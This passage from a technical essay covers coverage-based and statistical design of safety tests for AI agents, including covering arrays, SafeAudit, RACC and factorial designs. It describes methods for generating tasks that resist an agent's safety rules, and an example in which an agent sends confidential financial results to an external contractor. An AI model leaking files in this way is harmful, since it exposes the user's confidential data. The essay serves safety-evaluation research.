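The backslash means "without", so Aₜ \ Bₜ contains the combinations that occur in A but not in B. If a month of the assistant's logs contains 24 of the 33 pairs and the benchmark lacks 9 of them, the set difference is 9/24, or 38%. In the other direction it is 1/16, or 6%, because one of the benchmark's 16 pairs is missing from the logs. The first figure is the share of pairs in the logs that the benchmark doesn't test, and the second is the share of pairs in the benchmark that don't occur in the logs.

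### Planes in Northern California

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of comparison in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* to predict how well a model trained on one data set will work on another. Their evidence comes from an aircraft recognition experiment that Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) describe in *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*. The researchers trained a network to recognise planes in about 22,000 images from Southern California, then tested it on about 10,000 from Northern California.

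The researchers described each image by the mean and variance of six colour measures, such as red, saturation and brightness, and divided each of these 12 factors into three levels. Combining the 36 levels with "plane" or "no plane" gives 72 pairs. The southern images contained 60 of these pairs and the northern images 67. Eight of the 67 northern pairs (12%) were missing from the south. All eight involved planes, and four combined a plane with low red, green, blue or brightness values. Only one of the 60 southern pairs (2%) was missing from the north.

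The gaps in coverage matched the failures. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, by Lanus and Freeman, reports that the model trained on southern images did worse in the north, while a model trained on northern images had no such drop in the south. But this is a single pair of data sets, and a random guess about which model would do worse has a 50% chance of being right.

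Cody, Adams and colleagues also used the gaps to choose extra training images. The southern model was 93% accurate on northern images. Adding 157 northern images that contained missing five-way combinations raised its accuracy to 97%, compared with 95% for the same number of random images. However, the comparison favours the chosen images because the researchers removed the added images from the northern test set. If the chosen images were unusually hard, removing them made the test easier, which could explain up to about 1.5 points of the two-point advantage.

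### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, ran a larger test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations. Each image had four factors:

- the digit (10 levels)
- whether the digit has a closed loop (2 levels)
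- the average pixel value (4 levels)
- the image's region on a map that places similar images close together (25 levels)

The researchers made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then split the rotated images into those that contained only pairs found among the upright digits and those with at least one new pair. All figures in the table are percentages.

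| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, no new pair | Accuracy, at least one new pair | Pairs in the rotated set that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95 | 96 | 81 | 7 |
| 30° | 75 | 76 | 51 | 5 |
| 45° | 44 | 49 | 18 | 10 |
| 60° | 27 | 31 | 10 | 7 |
| 75° | 20 | 24 | 9 | 7 |
| 90° | 17 | 21 | 9 | 9 |

At every rotation, the network did much worse on images with a new pair. This is good evidence that new pairs can help identify difficult cases within a data set. But at 90°, the network also misread 79% of the images with no new pair, so the absence of a new pair did not indicate that the network would read an image correctly.

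The overall coverage figure was a poor guide to accuracy. The share of new pairs was 7% at rotations of both 15° and 75°, but accuracy fell from 95% to 20%. Cody, Lanus and colleagues emphasise the reverse figure, the share of upright pairs missing from the rotated set, which rose steadily from 4% to 28% as accuracy fell. That rise shows that the two sets became less alike, but the figure doesn't count the unfamiliar combinations the network had to handle.

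The result also depended on including the map region as a factor. Without it, coverage had no correlation with errors, because rotation hardly affects a digit's loop or average pixel value. A tester who chose only the obvious factors would have learned nothing useful from coverage.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues present the results of their digit study as a rebuttal of Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), who found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs that a network misclassified. Both findings can be true, because Li, Ma and colleagues measured coverage using the activity of a network's neurons, while the digit study used features of the data.

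### How often a combination occurs

Ordinary coverage counts a pair once, no matter how many tests contain it. In the example benchmark, 80 tasks combine English with email and only five combine Swahili with files, but each pair adds the same amount to the total. If the tester requires at least ten tasks per pair, coverage falls from 16 to 14 of the 33 pairs.

Frequency matters even more in training data, because a model may learn little from a combination that appears only once. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed measures of how often combinations occur and tried them in a pilot study with several classical machine-learning algorithms on one open data set. They found that uneven frequencies could improve or harm performance, and that adding data didn't necessarily remove the effect. Standard methods for ranking feature importance also failed to predict where uneven frequencies would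 matter. A tester therefore can't assume that the rarest pair in the data is the most likely to cause errors.

An experiment can help decide which factors belong in the input model. Lanus and Freeman describe a method that leaves one combination out of the training data, trains a new model, and compares its results on test images with and without that combination. In a talk also called *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) report results for satellite images of aircraft. Image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that were real) and recall (the share of real aircraft that the model found). Season affected only recall, with a p-value of 0.038, which is weak evidence given that the researchers tested five factors on several measures. Camera angle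 had no detectable effect. Using this method on a large language model would require retraining it for every combination, which is far too expensive.

NIST and Virginia Tech now have a joint project on this work. The project's NIST web page, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES*, offers tutorials and exercises with CoDEX, a tool that calculates coverage and plots a model's performance against it. As part of the project, Chandrasekaran, Lanus and colleagues (2024) survey uses of combinatorial coverage throughout the development of machine-learning systems.

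Most of these studies measure gaps in classifiers' training data. A classifier may fail on a combination because that combination was missing from its training data. A gap in a safety benchmark doesn't make an agent fail, but the benchmark will miss any failure there. The experiments on planes and digits are therefore no evidence that an agent will behave worse on the combinations a benchmark leaves out.

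### What a coverage figure certifies

A missing pair is a property of the tests, so a tester can identify it without running the agent or judging its answers. If the labels in the example are correct, no task combines Hindi with the browser, so the benchmark can't have detected a failure that requires both.

A covered pair, by contrast, doesn't show that the agent behaves safely. Coverage doesn't depend on test results, so the figure would still be 48% if the agent failed all 200 tasks. A single easy task is enough to cover a pair, and an agent that passes it may still fail a harder task with the same labels. The emergency-braking experiments also showed that a test suite with higher coverage doesn't necessarily find more failures.

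The percentage also depends on the input model. If the vendor adds a fourth language and the benchmark stays the same, the number of possible pairs rises from 33 to 40 and coverage falls from 48% to 40%. Merging two kinds of harm into one can raise coverage. Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should therefore also publish the factors, levels, constraints and missing pairs. The list of missing pairs is more useful than the percentage, because a developer can decide whether "Hindi, browser" matters and write a task for it.

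Many agent tasks need several tools, so labelling them with a separate on/off factor for each tool often works better than using a single "tool" factor. The tester should also decide whether "browser on" means that the agent could use the browser or that it did. A wrong label can hide a gap in coverage, particularly if only one task is labelled as containing a given pair of values.

### SafeAudit's test of benchmarks

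*Who Tests the Testers?* looks for gaps without a fixed list of factors. In this paper, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) present SafeAudit, a program that writes new test cases and checks whether the lessons of an existing benchmark would prevent the agent from failing them. It has four steps:

1. A language model lists 25 ways in which a sequence of tool calls could go wrong in a particular environment, such as email.
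2. The model turns each of these patterns into 20 concrete tasks, making 500.
3. Another prompt turns each case in the existing benchmark into a safety rule beginning "MUST" or "MUST NOT". An algorithm picks a small set of rules that together make the agent safe on all the benchmark's cases, and people remove duplicates.
4. The program adds the rules to the agent's instructions one after another and drops each new task as soon as a judge model rates the agent's actions as safe. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 tasks that are still unsafe at the end.

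In one example, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly financial results to the "billing head". The address book has two matches, one of them an external contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to the contractor because that entry comes first. If the benchmark's rules cover suspicious links but not ambiguous names, the agent is likely to keep handling this task unsafely.

Chen and colleagues applied SafeAudit to four environments from each of three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers everyday tasks, AgentHarm covers harmful requests, and ToolSafety covers the misuse of external services. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, SafeAudit extracted between 7 and 20 rules per environment. They compared SafeAudit with two other ways of generating tasks. DirectGen prompts a language model for possible failures, and SIRAJ starts from a fixed list of risk categories. The next table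 gives the average uncovered rate over the 12 environments, calculated from the published results.

| Agent | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% | 30% | 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 17% | 19% |

The paper's main finding is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns uncovered. The uncovered share averaged 31% across three agents and 12 environments, but it exceeded 20% in only 19 of the 36 agent-environment combinations and stayed below 20% in every AgentHarm environment. SIRAJ scored higher than SafeAudit in five of the 36 combinations.

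A rate of 20% means that one in five of the *generated* tasks stayed unsafe. It isn't a share of all the unsafe things an agent could do, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge are unlimited. They don't claim to measure absolute completeness.

### Why the uncovered rate moves

The uncovered rate depends heavily on which generator writes the tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the same benchmarks appear 23% incomplete with DirectGen and 45% incomplete with SafeAudit. SafeAudit's prompt, unlike DirectGen's, tells the model to "maximize rule resistance" and discard patterns that simple rules would block, which directly favors a high uncovered rate. These instructions are sensible for finding weaknesses, but they make the rate a poor estimate of how much a benchmark misses.

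Repetition can also inflate the rate. Each pattern produces 20 of the 500 tasks, so one pattern can add up to four percentage points. The researchers therefore classified the remaining unsafe tasks by how the fault arises (five levels), where it occurs in the agent's work (four levels), and a short free-form description. The first two factors make 20 pairs, much like the pairs in ordinary combinatorial coverage. In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's remaining tasks were new by this classification. However, a language model assigned the labels and decided whether the descriptions matched.

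The uncovered rate also depends on the judge. In the Agent-SafetyBench email environment, it was 56.4% with a specially trained Qwen model as judge and 45.8% with GPT-4.1. In the banking environment, it was 37.8% with Qwen and 43.6% with GPT-4.1. SafeAudit outperformed the baseline with both judges, but its lead in the email environment fell from 25 points with Qwen to 12 with GPT-4.1. The Qwen judge is 91.5% accurate, so its errors could account for much of the uncovered rate for strong agents such as GPT-5, whose rates ranged from 6.6% to 13.4%.

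Even with the generator and the judge fixed, the rate depends partly on the agent. For the same benchmark in the email environment, it was 45% with Qwen3-32B and 9.8% with GPT-5. A weaker agent may fail to follow a suitable rule in its instructions, and SafeAudit then counts the task as a gap in the benchmark.

Chance can push the rate in the opposite direction. Suppose an agent acts unsafely on a task in 90% of runs and none of the rules makes a difference. The email environment has 12 rules, so the task gets 12 attempts, and the probability that the agent acts unsafely in all of them is 0.9¹², or 28%. A benchmark that produces more rules can therefore look more complete just because each task gets more attempts.

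SafeAudit is most useful for finding specific failures, such as the email to the wrong billing head. A developer can check each one and add it to the benchmark, whatever the uncovered rate is.

### Coverage inside the model

Another approach is to measure coverage from a model's internal activity, which avoids hand-made factors. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records the activity in a language model's middle layers as it processes 100 harmful prompts. It then uses a statistical method called principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which this activity varies most, and treats these as safety concepts. One of its six measures is a form of pairwise coverage with these concepts as the factors. It counts how many of the 2,016 possible pairs of concepts are active together in at least one test prompt.

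Wei and colleagues tested the six measures on Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5, all with about 7 billion parameters. Adding harmless prompts to a safety test suite should hardly change a good measure. On the SorryBench collection, adding them raised the average of the six measures by only 0.76%, while older measures based on individual neurons rose by 21.56%. On the ORBench collection, adding successful jailbreaks raised the six measures by 17.89% and the neuron measures by 12.89%.

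This approach requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model don't have. It still depends on people to select the 100 harmful prompts and set the level at which a concept counts as active. With the researchers' settings, the original SorryBench sample already covered practically all the pairs in Qwen 2.5, so the pair measure couldn't show any improvement. The same sample covered 45% of the pairs in Vicuna.

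The directions also have no names, so a tester who learns that concepts 12 and 40 never occur together has no obvious way to write the missing test. With a named pair such as "Hindi, browser", the tester already knows part of what the test should contain.

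## Is a covering array the right design when failures are a matter of probability?

A test suite covers the pair "Hindi, browser on" as soon as one test contains it. One test is enough if a faulty pair makes the product fail every time, and covering arrays rest on that assumption. Grömping (2024), in *Implementing arrays for fault detection in R software*, states explicitly that, barring mistakes, repeating a test gives the same outcome. A language model, however, may disclose a file in one run of a test and refuse in the next. Each test then has a failure rate, the probability that the product fails on any given run, and a single pass is weak evidence that this rate is low.

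### How many runs does a pair need?

Take the office assistant with its eight settings and a pairwise array of 24 rows. Each language occurs in four rows, so a given language and a given switch position share two rows on average. Suppose that one such pair fails 5% of the time and that nothing else ever fails. If the pair occurs in m rows, the tester runs each row r times and the pair's failure rate is p, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

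1 − (1 − p)^(m × r).

With two rows and one run per row, the chance is about 10%. With 30 runs per row, it is about 95%. Running every row of the array 30 times takes 720 runs in total, compared with 69,120 for running all 2,304 configurations 30 times each.

Failures in some pairs are more likely to be missed than average. In the array printed for the office assistant, each language appears in only one row with "email on" and in only one row with each persona. For these pairs, 30 runs per row have only a 79% chance of showing a failure that occurs 5% of the time. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance.

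| Failure rate of the pair | Runs that must contain the pair | Total runs if the pair has only one of the 24 rows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 120 |
| 5% | 59 | 1,416 |
| 1% | 299 | 7,176 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 71,880 |

The number of runs needed to be likely to see a failure is roughly three divided by the failure rate. A failure that happens once in a thousand runs can still matter in a product with millions of users, but a tester who repeats 24 rows will probably miss it.

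### Repeating rows or adding new ones

The tester can raise the index λ, the minimum number of rows in which each pair must occur, instead of running the same rows again. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggested this for their reordered answer options. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Dougherty, Green and Kim, 2023) explains that if a combination occurs in only one row, noise in that row can easily produce a wrong result, and that extra rows make this less likely.

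An ordinary array already contains some of this redundancy, but spreads it unevenly. Dougherty and colleagues show a seven-row array for 15 on/off factors in which 39% of the 420 pairs occur once, 46% twice and 14% three times. Setting a higher λ guarantees that every pair occurs at least λ times. For the office assistant, λ = 2 takes at least 48 rows and λ = 30 at least 720, the same number of runs as 24 rows repeated 30 times.

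If a failure depends only on the pair, both plans have the same chance of showing it, because the same number of runs contain the pair. The plans differ when a third setting also matters. Suppose the assistant fails 5% of the time in Hindi with the Companion preset and code execution off. In the printed array, the only row with Hindi and Companion has code execution on, so repeating the array will never show the failure. Among 30 different rows with Hindi and Companion, about 15 would have code execution off, and those runs would have a 54% chance of showing the failure at least once.

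It is therefore better to run a new row than to repeat an old one, unless changing the configuration takes a lot of time or money. But repeating a row measures that configuration's failure rate, which helps when the tester wants to know whether a failure was a rare accident.

### False alarms among 224 pairs

So far, only one pair could fail. Now suppose that every configuration fails 2% of the time, and that "Hindi, browser on" raises the rate to 7%. The pair appears in two rows, for a total of 60 runs. Testing its failure rate against the known 2% at the 5% significance level requires at least four failures in those 60 runs to flag the pair. With a 7% failure rate, that happens 61% of the time.

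But the array has 224 pairs, and the tester doesn't know which one to suspect. If no setting had any effect, testing each pair at the 5% level would still raise about 11 false alarms. These would tend to cluster, because every failed run counts against all 28 pairs in its row.

The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 224. Detecting the faulty pair then takes seven failures, and the pair produces that many only 12% of the time. Raising the number of runs per row from 30 to 130, or 3,120 runs in total, brings the chance to about 74%. Naming suspect pairs before the test needs fewer runs. If the tester writes down five pairs, dividing by five is enough, and the original 720 runs detect the faulty pair 41% of the time, provided it is one of the five. The other pairs can still supply leads for a second experiment.

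### Random rows

To see what the array's guarantee is worth, compare it with 24 configurations drawn at random, ignoring the constraints.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Chance that 24 random rows contain a given one | Pairs missed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language and persona | 24 | 64% | 8.6 |
| Language and approval mode | 18 | 75% | 4.6 |
| Language and switch | 60 | 88% | 7.4 |
| Persona and approval mode | 12 | 88% | 1.5 |
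| Persona and switch | 40 | 96% | 1.6 |
| Approval mode and switch | 30 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Two switches | 40 | 99.9% | 0.04 |

Random rows miss about 24 of the 224 pairs, and nearly all of the missing pairs involve a language or a persona. For a product with only on/off switches, 24 random rows would do almost as well as a covering array. Factors with many levels need more random rows to cover every pair. On average, it takes 91 random rows before every language has occurred with every persona.

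A tester without a covering array generator can get much of the benefit by hand. If the 24 rows pair each language with each persona once and the other six settings are random, the number of missing pairs falls from 24 to about nine.

However, missing a pair matters less when the pair fails only occasionally. The next table gives the chance that 24 tests, each run once, show a failure caused by a particular combination of language and persona.

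| Failure rate of the pair | Pairwise array | Random rows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 4.9% |

At a 5% failure rate, the guarantee that the pair will appear has almost no value. Random rows sometimes omit the pair, but they sometimes contain it two or three times, and on average both designs run it once. The two designs also perform almost equally with more runs. The array with 30 runs per row shows this failure 79% of the time, and 720 random configurations, each run once, show it 78% of the time.

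The published comparisons fit this arithmetic. Covering arrays beat random choice in Wan and Wang's trial, which used few queries and got mostly repeatable answers. They had no clear advantage in the much larger trial on unsafe replies.

Older evidence for covering arrays comes from ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* cites fault reports in which pairwise testing could detect over 70% of faults and three-way testing about 90%. Dougherty and colleagues cite only about half for pairwise testing, so the share varies between collections of faults. Neither figure measures how many of the same faults an equal number of random tests would have found.

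The metrics study examined 295,624 test suites for eight open-source projects and found that the share of value combinations a suite covers predicts how well it detects faults. This supports high coverage for software with repeatable faults, but a large random suite can have high coverage too.

### Covered pairs with unknown effects

Besides finding failures, many testers want to know how much each setting raises the failure rate, and whether two settings together raise it more than their separate effects would suggest. Testers often can't learn this from a covering array, even if they repeat every row thousands of times.

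Four rows cover every pair of positions for three switches. Suppose that the tester has measured the failure rates exactly:

| Browser | Code execution | Memory | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 0% |
| off | on | on | 10% |
| on | off | on | 10% |
| on | on | off | 0% |

Memory may be causing the failures, or it may be harmless and the cause may be an interaction between browser and code execution. Both explanations fit because the rows that fail are the ones with memory on, and they are also the ones where exactly one of the other two switches is on. Statisticians call this problem confounding. More runs of these four rows can't resolve it, but a fifth row with all three switches on would, because the failure rate there should be 10% if memory is the cause and 0% if the interaction is.

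A model of the office assistant with an effect for every setting and every pair of settings has 107 unknowns: one overall average, 15 effects of single settings and 91 interaction terms. The 24 rows give only 24 average failure rates, too few to estimate all 107. At best they can estimate the 16 unknowns of a model without interactions, and if interactions exist, those estimates will include some of their effects.

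Grömping's example shows how much the two aims can differ. Six factors with 2, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8 levels have 3,360 combinations. An orthogonal array, in which all pairs of levels from the same two factors occur equally often, takes 1,680 rows. A pairwise covering array takes 56. Fifty-six rows would still be enough to cover every pair if there were 600 two-level factors instead of two, but 56 results are too few to estimate 600 separate effects.

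### Fractional factorial and D-optimal designs

A fractional factorial design is a subset of the configurations, balanced so that the effects of interest can be estimated. The office assistant's five switches have 32 configurations, and a half-fraction keeps the 16 in which an even number of switches is on. Those 16 are enough to estimate the average, the five switch effects and all ten pairwise interactions. Each pairwise interaction is mixed with the interaction of the other three switches, but this distorts the estimates little if three-way interactions are small.

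The resolution of a design, written as a Roman numeral, shows how serious the mixing is. At resolution III, a single factor's effect can mix with a pairwise interaction, as in the four-row example. At resolution IV, single effects do not mix with pairwise interactions, but pairwise interactions can mix with one another. The half-fraction of the five switches, which has 16 rows, is resolution V and separates single effects and pairwise interactions from one another. Covering every pair of switch positions takes only six rows.

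Constraints and factors with more than two levels, such as language and persona, make these fractions harder to use. If email requires the browser, for example, four of the 16 rows can't run. A D-optimal design handles both problems by letting a program choose the rows. The tester first lists the permitted configurations and the effects to estimate. The program writes each candidate set of tests as a matrix X, with one row per test and one column per effect, and looks for the set that maximises the determinant of XᵀX. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty in the estimates. A common algorithm starts with a random set and keeps swapping in the configuration that increases the determinant most, until no swap increases it further.

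The program chooses rows to estimate only the effects the tester lists, so the rows may not reveal an interaction that the tester left out. A longer list requires more rows, and estimating the office assistant's 107 unknowns takes at least 107 rows.

Random rows are also a reasonable alternative for estimating effects. In *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) study experiments that switch each treatment on at random with a chosen probability. They prove that one half is close to the best probability for estimating interactions, whatever the highest order of interaction in the model. The proof compares random designs only with one another, so it doesn't show that random rows match a good fractional factorial design of the same size. But a tester who has run many random configurations, with each switch on half the time,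 can use the same runs to look for failures and to estimate effects.

### Fifteen prompt components in 21 prompts

Researchers have begun to use designs of this kind on language models, though to test quality rather than safety. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, screened 15 instructions that a prompt for maths problems might include, such as "Think through this step by step." Long prompts can confuse a model, so each prompt contained exactly three of the 15. There are 455 such prompts, and the budget allowed 21 of them. Llama 3.1 8B answered the same 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, with each prompt.

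The 21 prompts can't cover every pair of instructions. The 15 instructions form 105 pairs and each prompt contains three of those pairs, so covering them all would take at least 35 prompts. Xie and colleagues instead chose prompts so that each instruction occurs about equally often and no pair occurs much more often than the others. They estimated only the separate effect of each instruction, so they can't tell whether two instructions interfere with each other.

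Two instructions clearly lowered accuracy, one to set up equations before computing and the other to organise the information in a table. To check such results, the researchers took the three instructions that looked most harmful under each of nine designs and tried them on new problems. For eight of the nine designs, accuracy fell by 4.2 to 7.1 points from a baseline of about 83%. The exception was one of the three designs the researchers had tuned with their own method.

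Helpful instructions were much harder to find. The other two tuned designs each identified three instructions as best, and these raised accuracy by 1.8 and 1.1 points, with standard errors of 1.6 and 1.3 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. A random design also gained 1.1 points. Xie and colleagues attribute that gain to chance, because the random design's estimates varied widely in precision. Their explanation is reasonable, but they built only one random design, and the small gains from their own designs could also be chance. The trial shows that 21 prompts can expose a large effect, but it gives little reason to prefer a tuned design to a random one for finding small effects.

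### A retrieval system with eight stages

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) applied a D-optimal design to systems that look up documents before a language model answers. It varied eight stages, including embedding (which turns text into numbers for searching), rewriting the user's question, reranking search results, and an "agentic gate" that checks or revises the work before the final answer.

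The eight stages have 30,720 configurations, and Levy and colleagues estimate that running them all would cost about $600,000 in model fees. They planned to run 242, enough to fit a model with 232 unknowns: the average, 22 single effects and 209 terms for interactions between the 28 pairs of stages. They then dropped 63 configurations that used one expensive method of preparing the documents, and 12 more failed, which left 167. Even without the dropped method, the model has 212 unknowns, too many for 167 results to determine. They acknowledge that they could not fit all the interactions together, but they say in an appendix that all 28 can be estimated. That can be true only of smaller models that include a few interactions at a time.

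Question rewriting and the agentic gate had the strongest interaction for faithfulness, the degree to which the retrieved documents support the answer. The interaction's partial η² (the variation it explains, divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation) was 0.191. For retrieval quality, the strongest interaction was between embedding and reranking, at 0.110.

The researchers ran a separate experiment on all 20 combinations of question rewriting and gate. The interaction was still statistically significant, but its partial η² was only 0.033. Some shrinkage is normal, because the largest of 28 estimates is likely to be inflated by chance. The measure also depends on how the analysis groups the data. For all 28 interactions together, the paper reports 0.040 when it treats every answer as a separate result and 0.428 when it averages the answers first. Levy and colleagues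 withdrew the lower figure because it treats answers from the same configuration as independent, the same mistake that produced false effects in IBM's simulation. They use the higher figure only as a sensitivity check.

The study also shows the problem with running many tests. Two of the 28 interactions for faithfulness had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. Only the one that the researchers followed up remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

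Interactions between settings mattered in practice. Judging by their separate effects, the three best single changes to retrieval should have improved its score by 47% together, but a system that combined them improved by only 17%. A tester who changes one setting at a time could be just as wrong about safety, because two settings that are mild separately may be unsafe together.

### Adapters for a coding agent

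*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies four additions to a coding agent that prepares input files for scientific simulators: document search, a short memory of useful conventions, a validator that the agent can call while it works, and a "stop hook" that prevents the agent from finishing with an invalid file. The paper uses factorial ablation, switching the additions on and off in combination, to see which ones help.

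Four switches have 16 configurations. The standard half-fraction, which has resolution IV, runs eight of them and can't separate the interaction between the validator and the stop hook from the interaction between search and memory. The validator and the stop hook perform the same check at different moments, so one may well be redundant when the other is on. A tester who used this half-fraction would get one combined estimate for the two interactions and couldn't rule out that search and memory had caused the effect. Running all 16 configurations avoids this problem.

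Average effects can also hide what an addition does. On difficult tasks for one simulator, the adapter raised the average score only from 0.720 to 0.789, but it reduced the variation between runs about 16-fold by preventing empty or invalid files. In a safety test, a setting that prevents rare disasters may matter more than one that improves the typical run. Different additions helped on different simulators, so effects estimated on one kind of task may not hold for another.

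### Predicting combinations from smaller tests

If interactions follow a regular pattern, a tester can predict the results of some combinations without running them. In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) try this with classifiers whose inputs have several disturbances at once, such as blur and changes of contrast and scale. Three disturbances with six strengths each (including "none") give 216 tests. One has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three. The program runs the tests with one or two disturbances and predicts the results of the 125 with all three.

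When disturbances act independently, the predicted accuracy under several at once is the product of the accuracies under each. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time under one disturbance, 80% under another and 70% under a third, it should be correct 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. The program compares these products with the measured accuracy under pairs of disturbances. Where they differ, it can use a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, trained on the smaller tests.

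On four image tasks and one language task, Arif and colleagues report an error of less than 7% in the estimated overall accuracy, with 60% to 80% fewer model runs. This is useful for mapping general performance, but in safety testing the error could exceed the 5% failure in the office assistant example. An overall average can also be right while the prediction for a particular combination is badly wrong. The approach also benefits from strengths that run from mild to severe, and languages and personas have no such order.

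Checking for independence takes many runs when failures are rare. The statistical test that Arif and colleagues propose requires more than 171 runs per combination at a 95% success rate, and more than 891 at 99%.

### Locating the cause

If a row gives the same outcome every time it is run, a tester can rule out every pair that occurs in a passing row, as in the driving tests. An ordinary covering array doesn't guarantee that only one pair will remain. In Grömping's 56-row array, one pair remains if only row 10 fails, but three remain if only row 36 fails.

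A locating array can identify which pairs are faulty, up to a stated number of faults. In an array designed for exactly one faulty pair, no two pairs occur in exactly the same set of rows, so the set of failing rows identifies the faulty one. Dougherty and colleagues give an example with seven rows for four on/off factors, alongside a covering array with six. Allowing for two faulty pairs is much harder. With 20 three-level factors there are 1,710 pairs of levels, and a program that builds such an array may have to compare the possible sets of two faulty pairs with one another, which takes over a trillion comparisons.

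A detecting array must meet a stricter condition than a covering array. Whichever combinations are faulty, up to a set number, every other combination must occur in at least one row that contains none of them. The tester can then rule out every combination that occurs in a passing row, which leaves only the faulty ones.

Random failures make this reasoning unreliable. Suppose a pair causes a failure in 5% of runs and appears in two rows, each run 30 times. About 34% of the time, one row will fail at least once while the other passes all 30 runs, and a tester who follows the rule will wrongly clear the pair. Dougherty and colleagues allow for noise by requiring that any two combinations that might be at fault appear in sets of rows that differ by several rows, which makes the array longer. This protects against an occasional wrong result, but a fault that doesn't show in most runs also requires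 many repeats of each row.

For the office assistant, it is simpler to start from a row that has failed and change one setting at a time. Suppose two of the row's eight settings together cause it to fail 5% of the time. The tester makes eight variants, each with one setting changed, and runs each variant 100 times. The two variants that remove a setting responsible for the failure should never fail, and there is about a 96% chance that all six of the others will fail at least once. This takes 800 runs, and the replacement levels must not cause failures themselves.

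### Adaptive search for rare failures

The tester can also use early results to decide where to spend later runs. Suppose each row is run ten times, which leaves 480 of the 720 runs, and one row fails. If that row's failure rate is 5%, giving it all 480 runs would produce 24 more failures on average, compared with 1.5 under the fixed plan of 30 runs per row. The extra failures help a developer reproduce and repair the fault.

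Such a scheme has no information to use until a run fails. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the first 240 runs will usually contain no failures. Guided search avoids this problem because it can follow a graded safety score before any run fails. But it doesn't make a rare failure more frequent within the same configuration and scenario.

### Comparing two versions of a model

A vendor who replaces the underlying model needs a fixed set of tests to run on both versions under the same conditions. A covering array is suitable because it includes every language, persona and tool, and neither version's results influenced the choice of rows. Rows found by searching for the old version's failures would be a poor choice because the old version failed some of them by chance and would fail them less often if they were repeated, so the new model could look safer even if it isn't.

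The number of runs still depends on the failure rates. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%, the tester needs about 430 runs of each version, or 18 per row. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% with the same probability takes about 2,300 runs of each. The comparison applies to the mix of settings in the array, which gives Swahili as much weight as English regardless of how many customers use each language.

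| Aim | Suitable design | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Find any failure with a few expensive tests | Pairwise array, especially with many-level settings | One run per row misses most occasional failures |
| Find any failure with hundreds of cheap runs | Many different configurations, random or with a high λ; guided search if a graded score exists | Very rare failures may still not appear |
| Estimate the effects of settings | Fractional factorial for switches; D-optimal for mixed levels and constraints | Effects left out of the model can distort the estimates |
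| Locate a cause | One change at a time from a failing row; a locating or detecting array if outcomes repeat | Occasional failures need many repeats |
| Compare model versions | The same array, scenarios and number of runs for both | The average doesn't reflect how customers use the product |
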